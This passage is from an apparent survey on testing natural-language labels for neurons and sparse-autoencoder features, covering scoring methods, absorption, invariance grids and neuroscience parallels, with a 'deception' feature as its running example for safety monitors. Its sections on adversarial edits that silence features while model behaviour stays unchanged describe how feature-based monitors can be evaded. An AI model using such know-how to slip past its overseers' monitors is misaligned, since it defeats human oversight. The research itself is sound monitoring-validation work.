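Researchers usually have a language model score labels, because nobody can check millions of them by hand. OpenAI introduced the first widely used method, simulation, in 2023 along with its labels for GPT-2 neurons. GPT-4 reads the label and a text excerpt, without seeing the real activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

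The weakness lies in the choice of excerpts. OpenAI used ten for each neuron, of which five contained its highest activations and five were random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The top five excerpts all contain "2000", so the mistake shows up only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If a share $p$ of all excerpts do, the chance of that is

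$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

If "2001" appears in one excerpt out of 1,000, the chance of detecting the error is 0.5%, even though half of what the label covers is wrong. OpenAI warned that labels with high scores could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

Paulo and colleagues had the scoring model make yes-or-no predictions instead of predicting activation strengths. A typical learned feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts, so a label is useful mainly if it separates active contexts from inactive ones. In *detection*, the model receives the label and a set of excerpts, some of which activate the feature, and outputs 1 or 0 for each whole excerpt to predict whether it activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the model has to identify the excerpts in which the marked tokens are the ones that activated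 the feature.

A label can pass detection while being wrong about which token the feature fires on, since the model classifies each excerpt only as a whole. Fuzzing can give a high score to a label that identifies the right tokens but ignores the context. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests.

EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad. Every firing involves "stop", so precision is perfect, but the feature doesn't fire on most uses of the word, so recall is low. The label "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow, since some of the firings follow "won't". Simulation tends to favour the broad label, because a model that predicts activity on every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation. Detection would show that this label is too broad only if the inactive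 excerpts included sentences such as "the bus will stop here". Random excerpts seldom contain the word, so step 4 of the procedure matters a lot.

All three methods also score the label and the scoring model together. Feldhus and Kopf object that a high score may be due to the scoring model's skill at spotting patterns rather than to a good description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the pipeline. In its version of simulation, the scoring model gives one number per text, whereas in OpenAI's it gave one per token. Two papers that both report a "simulation score" may therefore be reporting the results of different tests.

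A low score can mean either that the label is bad or that the unit has no describable pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, separate these two cases by testing learned features without labels. They show a judge four excerpts that activate a feature and one that does not, and ask for the odd one out. On 105 features from a small language model, human judges (the researchers themselves) chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They reached 78% when the activating excerpts came from the feature's strongest activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores ranked the features much as the human scores did, with a correlation of 0.83.

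If judges can find the odd one out but the label fails, somebody can probably write a better label. If they can't find it, new wording is unlikely to help. The test is fairly easy, though, because the odd excerpt comes from text that activates some other feature and will seldom closely resemble the others.

### Labels as true-or-false claims

In a generation test, a model writes new inputs that fit the label, and the researcher checks whether the unit fires on them. This measures recall directly, even for concepts that are rare in ordinary text. It doesn't measure precision, because every input is supposed to contain the concept. The results also depend on how varied the generated inputs are. For example, a model given the label "deception" may write twenty scenes in which a character lies to a detective, which leaves other kinds of deception untested.

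Huang and colleagues read each label as a strict claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on everything the label covers and on nothing else. By their count, about 1,700 of OpenAI's GPT-2 labels had scored at least 0.8 in simulation, and they tested a random 300 of these. To test whether a neuron fired on what its label covers, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence. To test whether it also fired on other text, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered it. In a manual check, more than 95% of the resulting sentences were valid.

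On average, recall was 0.64 and precision was 0.50. (Huang and colleagues swap these two terms because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's behaviour.) So these neurons failed to fire on about a third of the examples that matched their labels, and half of their firings in the test were on examples that didn't match. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, labelled as firing on reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not on "herself".

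The real labels still had an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons. But F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, because every simulation score in the sample was between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Even so, a label with a simulation score of 0.95 was no more reliable than one with a score of 0.8.

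The neurons may look worse than they are because the test counted any activation above zero as firing, so weak activations lowered precision as much as strong ones. The test also used plain neurons in an old model, and learned features might do better. However, many of the test sentences contained the concept by design, so precision on ordinary text could easily be below 0.50.

### Scores that miss a bad label

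Even with good inputs, a poorly chosen score can hide an error. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), by Oikarinen and colleagues, applies two sanity checks to scores. The *missing labels* test removes some of the inputs that a label covers, and the *extra labels* test adds inputs that the label should not cover. A sound score should get worse in both cases.

Many scores don't distinguish the right label from one that is too narrow or too broad. Consider a hypothetical feature that fires, always at the same strength, on exactly 100 of 10,000 passages. The right label covers those 100 passages, one that is too narrow covers only 50 of them, and one that is too broad covers all 100 plus 100 others.

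| Score | Right label | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Recall alone fails the missing labels test, as does any method that only generates positives from the label, and precision alone fails the extra labels test. Accuracy barely changes in either test, because the feature is inactive and the label does not apply on nearly all the passages. AUC falls for the broad label but barely changes for the narrow one, so only F1 and correlation fall clearly in both tests.

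*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* finds that cosine similarity, which is closely related to correlation, can fail when the same constant is added to every activation. Correlation avoids this by subtracting the mean first. OpenAI's simulation used correlation, so its formula was sound. The problem was the ten excerpts, because even a sound formula cannot distinguish the right label from a wrong one on inputs where the two agree.

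### Learned features with poor recall

The usual evidence for a learned feature is a page of excerpts that activate it, but these don't show the feature's recall. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured recall without using labels. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating excerpts, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature.

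The label was deliberately left out of the prompt. In early trials, adding an automatic label made the new texts *less* likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. Without a label, a failure can be attributed more clearly to the feature itself.

Most features with high label scores also fired on most of the new texts. In an autoencoder with about a million features for the model Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (just under 2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. Chance explains few of the 82, since a feature with a true recall of 0.9 would fire on five or fewer of ten independent texts only about once in 600 tries.

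Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, looked at 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature with a high label score. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the feature's real excerpts. The figure for real excerpts was 83%, so bad generated texts don't explain the failures.

The 6% may well be too low for learned features in general. Tian and colleagues kept only features that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fired when the surrounding text was cut short. These filters excluded 79% of the features in the widest autoencoders and favoured common, simple ones. The method also measures recall only on texts like the excerpts, although a label is meant to apply more widely. If the "deception" feature fires only on lies in crime novels, the model will write more lies in that style, and the feature will score perfectly even though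 it never fires on other kinds of deception, such as forged invoices.

One known cause of poor recall is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature goes silent because a more specific one has taken over part of its work. Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it with features for the first letter of a word. Suppose the network represents the word "lion" as the sum of two directions:

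$$h=u_{\text{L}}+u_{\text{lion}}$$

Here $u_{\text{L}}$ is the direction for words that begin with L. An autoencoder can rebuild $h$ with two active features, one for each direction. It can also learn a single "lion" feature whose direction is the whole sum, and leave the L feature off. The second solution is equally accurate and uses one fewer active feature, so training for sparsity favours it. The L feature then fires on words beginning with L, except "lion" and any other word that has its own feature.

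Absorption is easy to miss because each excerpt that activates the L feature contains a word beginning with L. A "deception" feature with the same problem would fire on most lies but not on phishing emails, which would activate another feature instead. A researcher can look for such gaps by listing subtypes of the concept, measuring recall on each, and checking which other features fire when the first does not.

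Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider autoencoders and in sparser ones. They also measured *feature splitting*, in which one feature of a small autoencoder becomes two or more in a larger one. A classifier for words beginning with L improved markedly when it could use two features instead of one, which suggests that the concept was split between them. For N, a second feature made little difference. Each feature in a split pair will have low recall for the whole concept, though the two together may cover it well.

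Tian and colleagues report a trend in the same direction. Average recall was 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Among autoencoders with the same number of features, recall was lower when fewer features were active at once. Absorption would produce this pattern, but they did not test whether it was the cause.

Wider autoencoders, by contrast, separate related concepts better. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared the 80 most active units for each class in several datasets. In a dataset of four parts of speech, all four classes shared about 38% of these units when the units were coordinates of the model's hidden state, about 18% when they came from 16,000 learned features, and even less with 65,000. The features of a wider autoencoder may therefore fire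 on fewer inputs that almost fit their labels, but also on fewer that do fit, and a single label score would hide this trade-off.

### Searching for counterexamples

Researchers can often use a failed test to find a better label. OpenAI asked GPT-4 to generate possible counterexamples to its own labels, ran them through the network, and then had GPT-4 revise the labels using the resulting activations. The revisions raised the labels' scores.

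Suppose the first label for the "stop" feature is "the word *stop*". The counterexample "the bus will stop here" does not activate the feature, so the label is narrowed to "*stop* after *don't*". Then "she won't stop" does activate it, so the label is broadened to "*stop* after a negated verb". Because each counterexample fits one candidate label but not another, two of them can do more to correct the label than many random sentences.

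Once a researcher revises a label to fit a counterexample, that counterexample no longer counts as held-out. A researcher who keeps revising until nothing fails will end up with a label that fits every sentence tried so far but may fit no others, so the revised label has to be tested on new inputs. If the "deception" feature turns out to fire only on spoken lies in fiction, the evidence supports only that narrower label, which is much less useful to a safety monitor.

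### A worked case: the "snowy mountain" neuron

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) carried out several of these steps on an image network and published the results for every label they confirmed. They trained the network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, including kitchens, streets and snowy mountains, and examined the 64 neurons of one late layer.

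For each neuron, researchers in one study collected the images that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that produced at most 20%. A program then used lists of the objects in each image to search a hierarchy of concepts from Wikipedia for the description that best separated the two groups. For neuron 0 it chose "snowy mountain", which sorted 98.6% of the images correctly. This accuracy was measured on the same images used to choose the label, and it leaves out every image between the 20% and 80% marks, where the difficult cases are likely to be.

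They then downloaded up to 100 images for each label from Google, so both the pictures and their source were new. They set aside a fifth of the images for a statistical test and confirmed a label if at least 80% of the rest activated the neuron. They confirmed 32 labels this way. Neuron 0 passed easily, as 95% of the snowy mountain images activated it.

The snowy-mountain neuron also fired on 53% of the images downloaded for other labels. If one image in 20 shows a snowy mountain, only about 9% of the images that activate the neuron will show one. Other confirmed neurons are less selective. The one for "fence" fired on 99% of the fence images and 78% of all the others. The rule for confirming a label requires a minimum recall but doesn't limit firing on other images, so a neuron that fired on every image would pass.

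The statistical test checks whether activations tend to be higher for a label's own images than for the others. Of the 32 confirmed neurons, 29 passed. The difference is large for neuron 0, which has a median activation of 5.99 for snowy mountains and 0.23 for the other images, and a higher threshold would remove many of its false firings. But a neuron can pass with a much smaller difference. A neuron for "pole, handrail" passed with medians of 2.23 and 1.05, although it fired on 69% of the other images.

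On the reserved images, five of the 32 confirmed neurons fell below 80%. One, labeled "bedroom, duvet", dropped from 85% to 65%. Some of this is noise, since there were only 20 images for each label. But when researchers select labels by their scores, those that barely pass the threshold have often passed by luck, and they tend to score lower the next time.

The main gap in this test is the lack of near misses. The other images showed things like toilets, skyscrapers and dishwashers, most of which look nothing like a snowy mountain. Photographs of bare mountains, snowy streets and white clouds would show whether the neuron responds only when snow and a mountain appear together. Five other neurons received the same label, and the same photographs might also show how the six differ.

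### Labels for visual cells

Researchers who label brain cells in ordinary language face the same problem, with far less access to the units. *Letting the neural code speak* works around the limited access with "digital twins", networks trained on recordings to predict how each cell will respond to any picture. For each monkey cell, the procedure picked the 15 pictures, out of 1.2 million, predicted to excite it most. A language model summarised what those pictures had in common, and the resulting label was not revised. An image generator then made new pictures from the label, a program shifted, rotated and resized them to suit the cell, and the twin predicted the cell's response.

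For 96.1% of the 205 cells in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, the best of these pictures produced a stronger predicted response than 95% of natural images. Random pictures with the same adjustments did so for only 8.8%. The adjustments alone therefore can't explain the result, so the labels must contain information about what excites the cells.

Labels for what *suppresses* a cell did equally well in V4 but not in the primary visual cortex, where they worked for 57% of the cells, compared with 24% for random pictures. Cells there respond to properties that are hard to put into words, such as the exact tilt of an edge.

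This generation test is lenient. A cell passes if its best picture works, even if others that fit the label don't, so the 96.1% does not measure recall. Precision is untested because nobody generated near misses, so a cell that responds to any glossy sphere with a bright highlight would pass under the label "eye". The language model was instructed to give concrete descriptions of shape and texture instead of names of objects, which reduces this risk.

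The pictures were also never shown to the monkeys. The twins were accurate enough for only 52% of the recorded V4 cells, so the labels that passed cover about half of them. The image generator, the language model and the twins were all trained on similar photographs, so they could share errors that the monkeys' cells don't have. The next step is to show the monkeys the pictures.

In *Can neurons speak?*, Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026) trained a network to turn the firing of many mouse cells into the internal code of an image-captioning model, which then writes a sentence about what the animal is watching. To test it, they withheld nearly seven seconds from the middle of a 30-second film. On a scale where 1 means that two sentences have the same meaning, the descriptions of the withheld scene scored 0.37 against reference captions, while jumbled words scored 0.02.

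Jumbled words are too easy a comparison because a random but grammatical caption scores about 0.28, which reduces the descriptions' advantage from 0.35 to about 0.09. A stricter test used 18 photographs not used in training. Descriptions scored 0.28 against the right photograph's caption and 0.22 against a different photograph's caption, a small but statistically significant difference.

The descriptions beat a random caption only when tested on about 30 cells from the primary visual cortex, or 50 to 100 from other visual areas. With ten cells, they were nearly useless. Although the recordings resolve single cells, the tests validate descriptions only for groups of cells.

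Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compare three genetic types of cell and tentatively suggest that one type, VIP cells, responds more to lighting and atmosphere than to objects. The features behind this suggestion barely changed when the team recalculated the result on 200 random resamples of the data. But every resample came from the same film, so this doesn't test whether the result holds for another film. The film was a dark film noir with dramatic lighting, so responses to it are weak evidence about whether the cells respond to lighting in general.

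## Testing a claim of invariance

A unit can do well on new inputs and still respond to only one way of presenting the concept. Suppose the "deception" feature has good precision and recall on English stories in which a character tells a lie. The label suggests that it would also fire on the same story in French or as a comic strip. That is a claim of invariance, meaning that the response stays the same when the concept is presented in a different form. *Selectivity and invariance for visual object perception* (Ison and Quian Quiroga, 2008) gives the example of a robot that has to recognise Robert De Niro throughout a film, including from new angles, without confusing him with Al Pacino.

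### What the claim says

Let $a(x)$ be a unit's activation on an input $x$, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be a named set of changes that leave the concept in place. The unit is invariant over $\mathcal{T}$ if, for every input $x$ that contains the concept and every change $T$ in the set,

$$|a(T(x))-a(x)|\le\varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in the unit's activation that still counts as "about equal." A researcher should fix it in advance and keep it small compared with the difference in activation between inputs that contain the concept and inputs that don't.

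A claim that a unit is invariant means little until someone specifies which changes it covers. Almost any unit is invariant to some trivial change, and none is invariant to every change. For example, a story about a lie is still about a lie after it is encrypted, but no unit can detect the lie if the model can't read the cipher. Each change tested must also preserve the concept. Replacing "she lied about the vase" with "she was wrong about the vase" removes the deception, though it looks like rewording, so the activation should fall.

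Invariance is evidence that a unit represents a concept only if the unit is also selective for that concept. A unit whose activation is always 3 is perfectly invariant but represents nothing. (Pohl and colleagues' information-theoretic measure of invariance is undefined for such a unit because its denominator is zero.) In practice the problem is harder to spot. For example, a feature that fires on all dialogue will still fire when a researcher translates a character's lie into French. If the researcher tests only lies, they may wrongly conclude that the feature represents deception in both languages.

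Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues (2007), in *Trade-Off between Object Selectivity and Tolerance in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, distinguish absolute tolerance from relative tolerance. Absolute tolerance means that a unit's response stays the same when an object changes, for example in size. Relative tolerance is weaker and means that only the unit's order of preference among objects stays the same. A cell that fires 50 spikes a second to a cup and 10 to a shoe might fire 5 and 1 when both are smaller. It still prefers the cup, but it responds less to the small cup than to the large shoe.

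### A grid of concepts and forms

A single grid can test selectivity and invariance together. Each row is a concept, each column is a form, and each entry is the unit's mean activation $m(c,f)$ over a few dozen held-out inputs that present concept $c$ in form $f$. The score is the gap between the weakest entry for the labelled concept $c^*$ and the strongest entry for any other concept:

$$G=\min_f m(c^*,f)-\max_{c\neq c^*,\,f} m(c,f)$$

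A unit with constant activation has a gap of zero. If the gap is positive, the same threshold separates the typical input with the concept from the typical input without it in every form.

The figures below are invented and describe a "deception" feature in a model that accepts text and pictures. The first row is based on a story in which Anna breaks a vase and blames the cat. The reworded version avoids words such as "lie", and the picture is a comic strip. In the indirect version nobody describes a lie, but Anna's mother learns that the cat was at the vet's all day.

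| | Reworded | In French | Picture | Indirect mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6.1 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| A well-kept secret | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| An honest mistake | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A quarrel | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

For the first three forms, the lowest entry for deception is 4.2 and the highest for anything else is 2.3, so the gap is 1.9 and the claim holds. Adding indirect mention lowers the lowest entry for deception to 1.3, so the gap becomes 1.3 − 2.3 = −1.0 and the claim fails. A threshold of 3 would miss the typical indirect mention of deception. A threshold of 1.2 would catch it, but the feature would then also fire on the typical secret in three forms and on the typical picture of a quarrel.

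Deception still has the highest entry in every column, so relative invariance holds for all four forms. That would be enough for someone who knows the form of each input and can set a separate threshold for each form, but not for a monitor that uses a single threshold.

The gap is also a looser test than the definition. With a margin of 2, the entries for the first three forms count as about equal, but with a margin of 1, the picture also fails the definition. Noise usually makes the gap look too small, because the lowest of several noisy averages tends to be too low and the highest too high, so each entry needs enough inputs. Since the entries are averages, the feature may still fail to activate on individual lies even when the gap is good.

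### Size and position in monkey cortex

Neuroscientists first tested invariance with simple geometric changes, and even these often altered the response greatly. *Size and position invariance of neuronal responses in monkey inferotemporal cortex* reports that 21% of the cells studied responded to sizes spanning more than a factor of 16, while 43% responded over a range of less than a factor of 4.

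DiCarlo and Maunsell (2003), in *Anterior Inferotemporal Neurons of Monkeys Engaged in Object Recognition*, trained two monkeys to identify small shapes shown at the centre of gaze or 1.5 degrees to either side, roughly a finger's width at arm's length. The median response of the 146 inferotemporal cells fell by about 60% between positions, and 52% of the cells did not respond at all in at least one position. This was unexpected for such a small shift, because earlier studies had found that these cells respond across 10 to 30 degrees of the visual field. Each cell's order of preference among the shapes stayed largely the same, as did the monkeys' speed and accuracy.

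The animals' recognition was therefore much more invariant to position than the typical cell's response. Their ability to ignore position must have come from combining many cells or from another part of the brain. Similarly, a language model may understand a lie equally well in English and French without containing any unit that responds equally to both. DiCarlo and Maunsell suspect that the small shapes, the long training at fixed positions or the nearby distractors made the cells unusually sensitive to position, so the 60% may not apply to ordinary viewing.

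Zoccolan and colleagues found that highly selective cells in monkeys were typically less tolerant of changes to an image than less selective cells. They showed the monkeys 213 pictures, then took one that excited a cell strongly and changed its position, size and contrast, or added a second object beside it. One might expect the opposite result, since a cell that detects a combination of features unique to one object could ignore everything else. But the finding makes sense if a selective cell needs several features at once, because a change that weakens any of them will weaken the response.

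*Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* reports the opposite of what Zoccolan and colleagues found, that selective cells are also more invariant. But it measures whether a cell keeps its preferences among shapes, while Zoccolan and colleagues measured whether the response persists, and a cell can keep its preferences while losing most of its response. *Selectivity and Tolerance ('Invariance') Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates* (Rust and DiCarlo, 2010) found that both properties increase between V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, which is compatible with a trade-off among the cells within one area. Someone judging a label therefore can't treat good selectivity on one form as evidence of invariance to others.

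### Pictures, written names and spoken names

A face and a written name have no visual features in common, so a cell that responds to both is much better evidence for a concept than one that responds to a small cup and a large cup, which have the same shape. Some of the cells in Quian Quiroga and colleagues' 2005 recordings responded to both faces and written names, and Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues tested this systematically in *Explicit encoding of multimodal percepts by single neurons in the human brain* (2009). They showed each patient three pictures of a person or thing, together with its written name and its name spoken by a computer. Roy describes one cell that fired in response to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but not to any other picture, text or sound.

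Kubska and Kamiński (2021), in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, report that invariance across pictures and across senses grows stronger at higher levels of the medial temporal lobe, with the hippocampus at the top. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a cell in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, its smell and its written name. Another cell did the same for liquorice, but it also responded to the smell of anise, which liquorice sweets often contain.

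Finding a response to every form does not show that the responses are equal. Many earlier studies presented each item only six times, which is too few to compare response strengths. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, used the same five forms but presented each one 30 times. Of 450 units, 35 responded to at least one person, giving 47 pairs of a unit and a person it responded to. In 77% of these pairs, the unit fired more to the three pictures of that person than to pictures of other people. The unit did this and also responded to both the written and the spoken name in only 28% of the 47 pairs.

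They then took pairs of forms that had both produced a response, and tested whether the two responses differed in strength or in timing.

| Pair for the same person | Strength differed | Timing differed |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 20% | 8% |
| A picture and the written name | 35% | 44% |
| A picture and the spoken name | 37% | 55% |

The units are therefore fairly invariant across pictures, but much less so between pictures and names. These percentages also leave out every case in which a name produced no response. On a grid like the one above, most of these units would pass if tested only with pictures but fail once names were added.

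Rey and colleagues also compared responses in cells that respond to two different people. In an earlier dataset, the strength of the response differed between the two people in 14% of pairs, which is not significantly different from the 20% for two pictures of the same person. So the strength of a cell's firing may distinguish Jennifer Aniston from Lisa Kudrow no better than it distinguishes two photographs of Aniston. Only the other rows of the grid can show whether the concept is Aniston or something she shares with Kudrow. Timing did carry some information, since it differed in 19% of the pairs with different people and about 9% of the pairs with the same person.

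Researchers can also reverse the test by keeping the picture fixed while the concept changes. Kubska and Kamiński describe an experiment with pictures that blended the faces of Whoopi Goldberg and Bob Marley. A cell that responded to Goldberg fired strongly when the patient recognised the blend as Goldberg, but not when the patient recognised it as Marley. This is good evidence that the cell was tracking recognition and not the features of the image. Another cell seemed to fail a test of selectivity because it fired to both the Sydney Opera House and the Bahá'í temple in India, but when the researchers asked, they found that the patient did not distinguish between the two buildings. The rows of a grid should therefore be concepts that the person or model under test can tell apart.

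Roy reports one experiment in which the concept took the form of a thought. Patients saw two overlaid pictures and tried to make one of them more visible by thinking about it, while a computer adjusted the image according to the firing of four of their cells. They succeeded in 69% of 864 trials. But the target picture was visible throughout, so attention to it could account for some of the firing.

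### Whether context changes the response

A concept can also stay the same while the situation changes. In rats and monkeys, cells in the hippocampus often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. If human concept cells did the same, a label such as "Jackie Chan" would be too broad, and the right label might be "Jackie Chan at a waterfall".

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this in nine patients. For each session they picked two people or places that had activated different cells, and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the narrator meets Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. The other story puts Chan in a different time and place. The patients learned the stories from pictures and a recorded voice, then told them from memory.

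Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places while the patients were learning the stories. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories. At a 1% significance threshold, 33 tests have a 28% chance of producing at least one such result even if the story has no effect. A classifier that used all the units in a session identified the person 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, which is no better than chance.

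Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, especially with 10 to 15 repetitions of each story. Rey and colleagues therefore also used an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. If $d$ is the true difference between two responses and $\delta$ is the largest difference that would count as negligible, the data have to rule out both

$$d\le-\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad d\ge\delta$$

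At least 95% of the comparisons that had shown no significant difference passed the test. This is the right kind of test for any claim of invariance, including claims about network units, because an ordinary significance test is less likely to detect a difference when there is less data, which makes a unit look more invariant.

Both stories used the same picture of Chan, so the cells may have been responding to an identical image. This is less of a concern for the recall phase, when the patients saw no picture of the person. None of the 22 units recorded during recall distinguished between the stories, although only 16 of them still responded to the person or place. All the people were familiar to the patients, and the result might be different for new acquaintances.

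*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) reports more influence from context. Sixteen patients compared pairs of pictures after reading a question such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?". Of 597 cells whose firing depended on the picture, 73 (12%) also fired differently depending on the question. One of these responded to a hamburger whatever the question, but most strongly when the patient was asked which item they had last seen in real life. Another 127 cells responded to the question but not to the picture. Only 50 of all 3,109 cells responded to particular combinations of picture and question.

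The two results conflict less than they seem to. If 12% of concept cells change with context, a sample of 33 would include at most one such cell about 8% of the time. The contexts also differ, because the questions in the second experiment changed what the patient had to do with the picture, while the stories changed only the background. Anyone claiming invariance to "context" should therefore specify whether they mean the surrounding story, the task or both. Similarly, a "deception" feature might respond equally to a lie in two different stories but differently depending on whether the user asks for a summary or asks who is lying.

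Even the cells whose responses changed with the question mostly kept their preferred picture, so they were still invariant in the relative sense. Learning can change a cell's preference, however, so a test of invariance describes the cell only as it was when tested. Kubska and Kamiński describe cells that responded to a particular person and came to respond to a second item, such as a landmark, after the patient had seen the two together a few times in a composite picture.

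### Image networks that can read

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes the closest match to these cells in an artificial network, found in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, images of the written word "spider", and Spider-Man, both in costume and in drawings. Another responded most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence, much as the Aniston cell also responded to Kudrow.

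But the invariance of these neurons also made the model easy to fool. When the researchers stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. Dollar signs activated a neuron that also responded to piggy banks, and adding them to an image of a poodle made CLIP classify the poodle as a piggy bank.

Whether a neuron's response to a dollar sign counts as a failure depends on the label. If the label is "the idea of money", the response is correct because a dollar sign is a form of that concept. If the label is "there is a piggy bank in the picture", the dollar sign is a non-target and belongs in another row of the grid. A person who reads "iPod" on an apple also thinks of an iPod but doesn't mistake the apple for one, so something else in the brain must distinguish the name from the object. The differences in timing between names and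 pictures are one possible basis for this distinction. Invariance is useful only until it removes distinctions that the label depends on, as when a "deception" feature responds equally to a lie and to the dictionary entry for "lie".

### Languages, rewording and small edits

Learned features in language models can be invariant over large changes of form. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., Anthropic, 2024) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages. It also fires on photographs of the bridge, which are a strong held-out test because the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text. Another feature fires on backdoors in code and on pictures of devices with hidden cameras.

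In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were active each time, along with others specific to the language of the answer. Across many passages and their translations, the languages shared more features in the model's middle layers than near the input and output, where the model has to deal with particular words. Whether a feature is invariant to language may therefore depend on the layer it comes from.

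These results show that such features exist, but not that any particular feature is one of them. Deception has no name or appearance as unmistakable as the bridge's. Averages over many features can also hide large differences between them. Even closely related forms can activate largely different units, as the two uses of `for` did in Wilam's code model. To claim that the "deception" feature works in French, a researcher has to test that feature in French.

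Ordinary rewording measures how a feature does on average, whereas an adversary looks for the worst case. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of the rewordings of a lie. That is a respectable result, but somebody who tries 20 rewordings has an 88% chance of finding at least one that leaves the feature silent, if the failures are independent:

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx0.88$$

An adversary who can compute which edits would change the activation needs far fewer attempts. In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Li and colleagues searched for such edits by replacing single tokens or adding a few at the end of a text. In most settings they tried, these edits altered which learned features were active, while the language model's behaviour stayed largely the same.

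The edits often produce odd text that no user would write by accident, so they are weak evidence of how features behave in normal use. But they show that a feature can change while the model's handling of the text does not, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read the model's "thoughts" from its features. Anyone claiming invariance should therefore specify whether the named set of changes includes edits chosen to make the unit fail.

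### Inputs that only the network treats as the same

All these tests start from changes that people consider irrelevant and check whether the unit's response stays the same. Feather and colleagues (2023) did the reverse in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looking for changes that don't affect a network's response and testing whether people ignore them too. The term "metamer" comes from colour science, where it refers to lights that differ physically but look identical.

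To make a model metamer, the researchers recorded a network's activations at one layer for a natural image or sound. They then started from noise and adjusted it step by step until it produced nearly the same activations at that layer:

$$\text{find } x' \text{ such that } h(x')\approx h(x)$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations at the chosen layer. Since every later layer receives almost the same numbers, the network assigns $x'$ to the same class as $x$. If the network is invariant only to differences that people also ignore, people should recognise $x'$ as well.

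People usually recognised metamers made from early layers, but often couldn't recognise those made from late layers, many of which looked or sounded like noise. This happened with both image and speech networks, including some that classify natural inputs about as well as people do. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, so many of the invariances were specific to one network. Training a network to resist adversarial edits made its metamers easier for people to recognise, but did not remove the difference between early and late layers.

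A metamer matches a whole layer, so every unit in that layer has nearly the same activation for the natural input and for its metamer. If a neuron in a late layer responds to dogs in every pose and light, it will respond about as strongly to a metamer of a dog that looks like noise to a person. A grid of photographs, drawings and written names would not reveal this, because nobody would think to include such noise. This mainly limits claims that a unit responds only to one concept, and it matters less for a unit that will only receive natural inputs. To find such inputs for the "deception" feature, a researcher would have to search for text that reproduces the activations that a lie produces, then ask people whether anybody in it is lying.

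## Testing whether the network uses the unit as the label says

A unit can pass every test of selectivity and invariance without affecting the rest of the network. Suppose the "deception" feature fires on lies in every form and on nothing else. A researcher could use it to detect lies, but the model might give the same answers whether or not the feature fired. To find out, the researcher has to change the feature's value and see what else changes.

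### Information that nothing reads

Suppose a later part of the network computes a single number from the activation vector $h$, using weights $w$, and a researcher reads the same vector along a direction $v$. If $v$ is at right angles to $w$, adding any amount of $v$ leaves the later number as it was:

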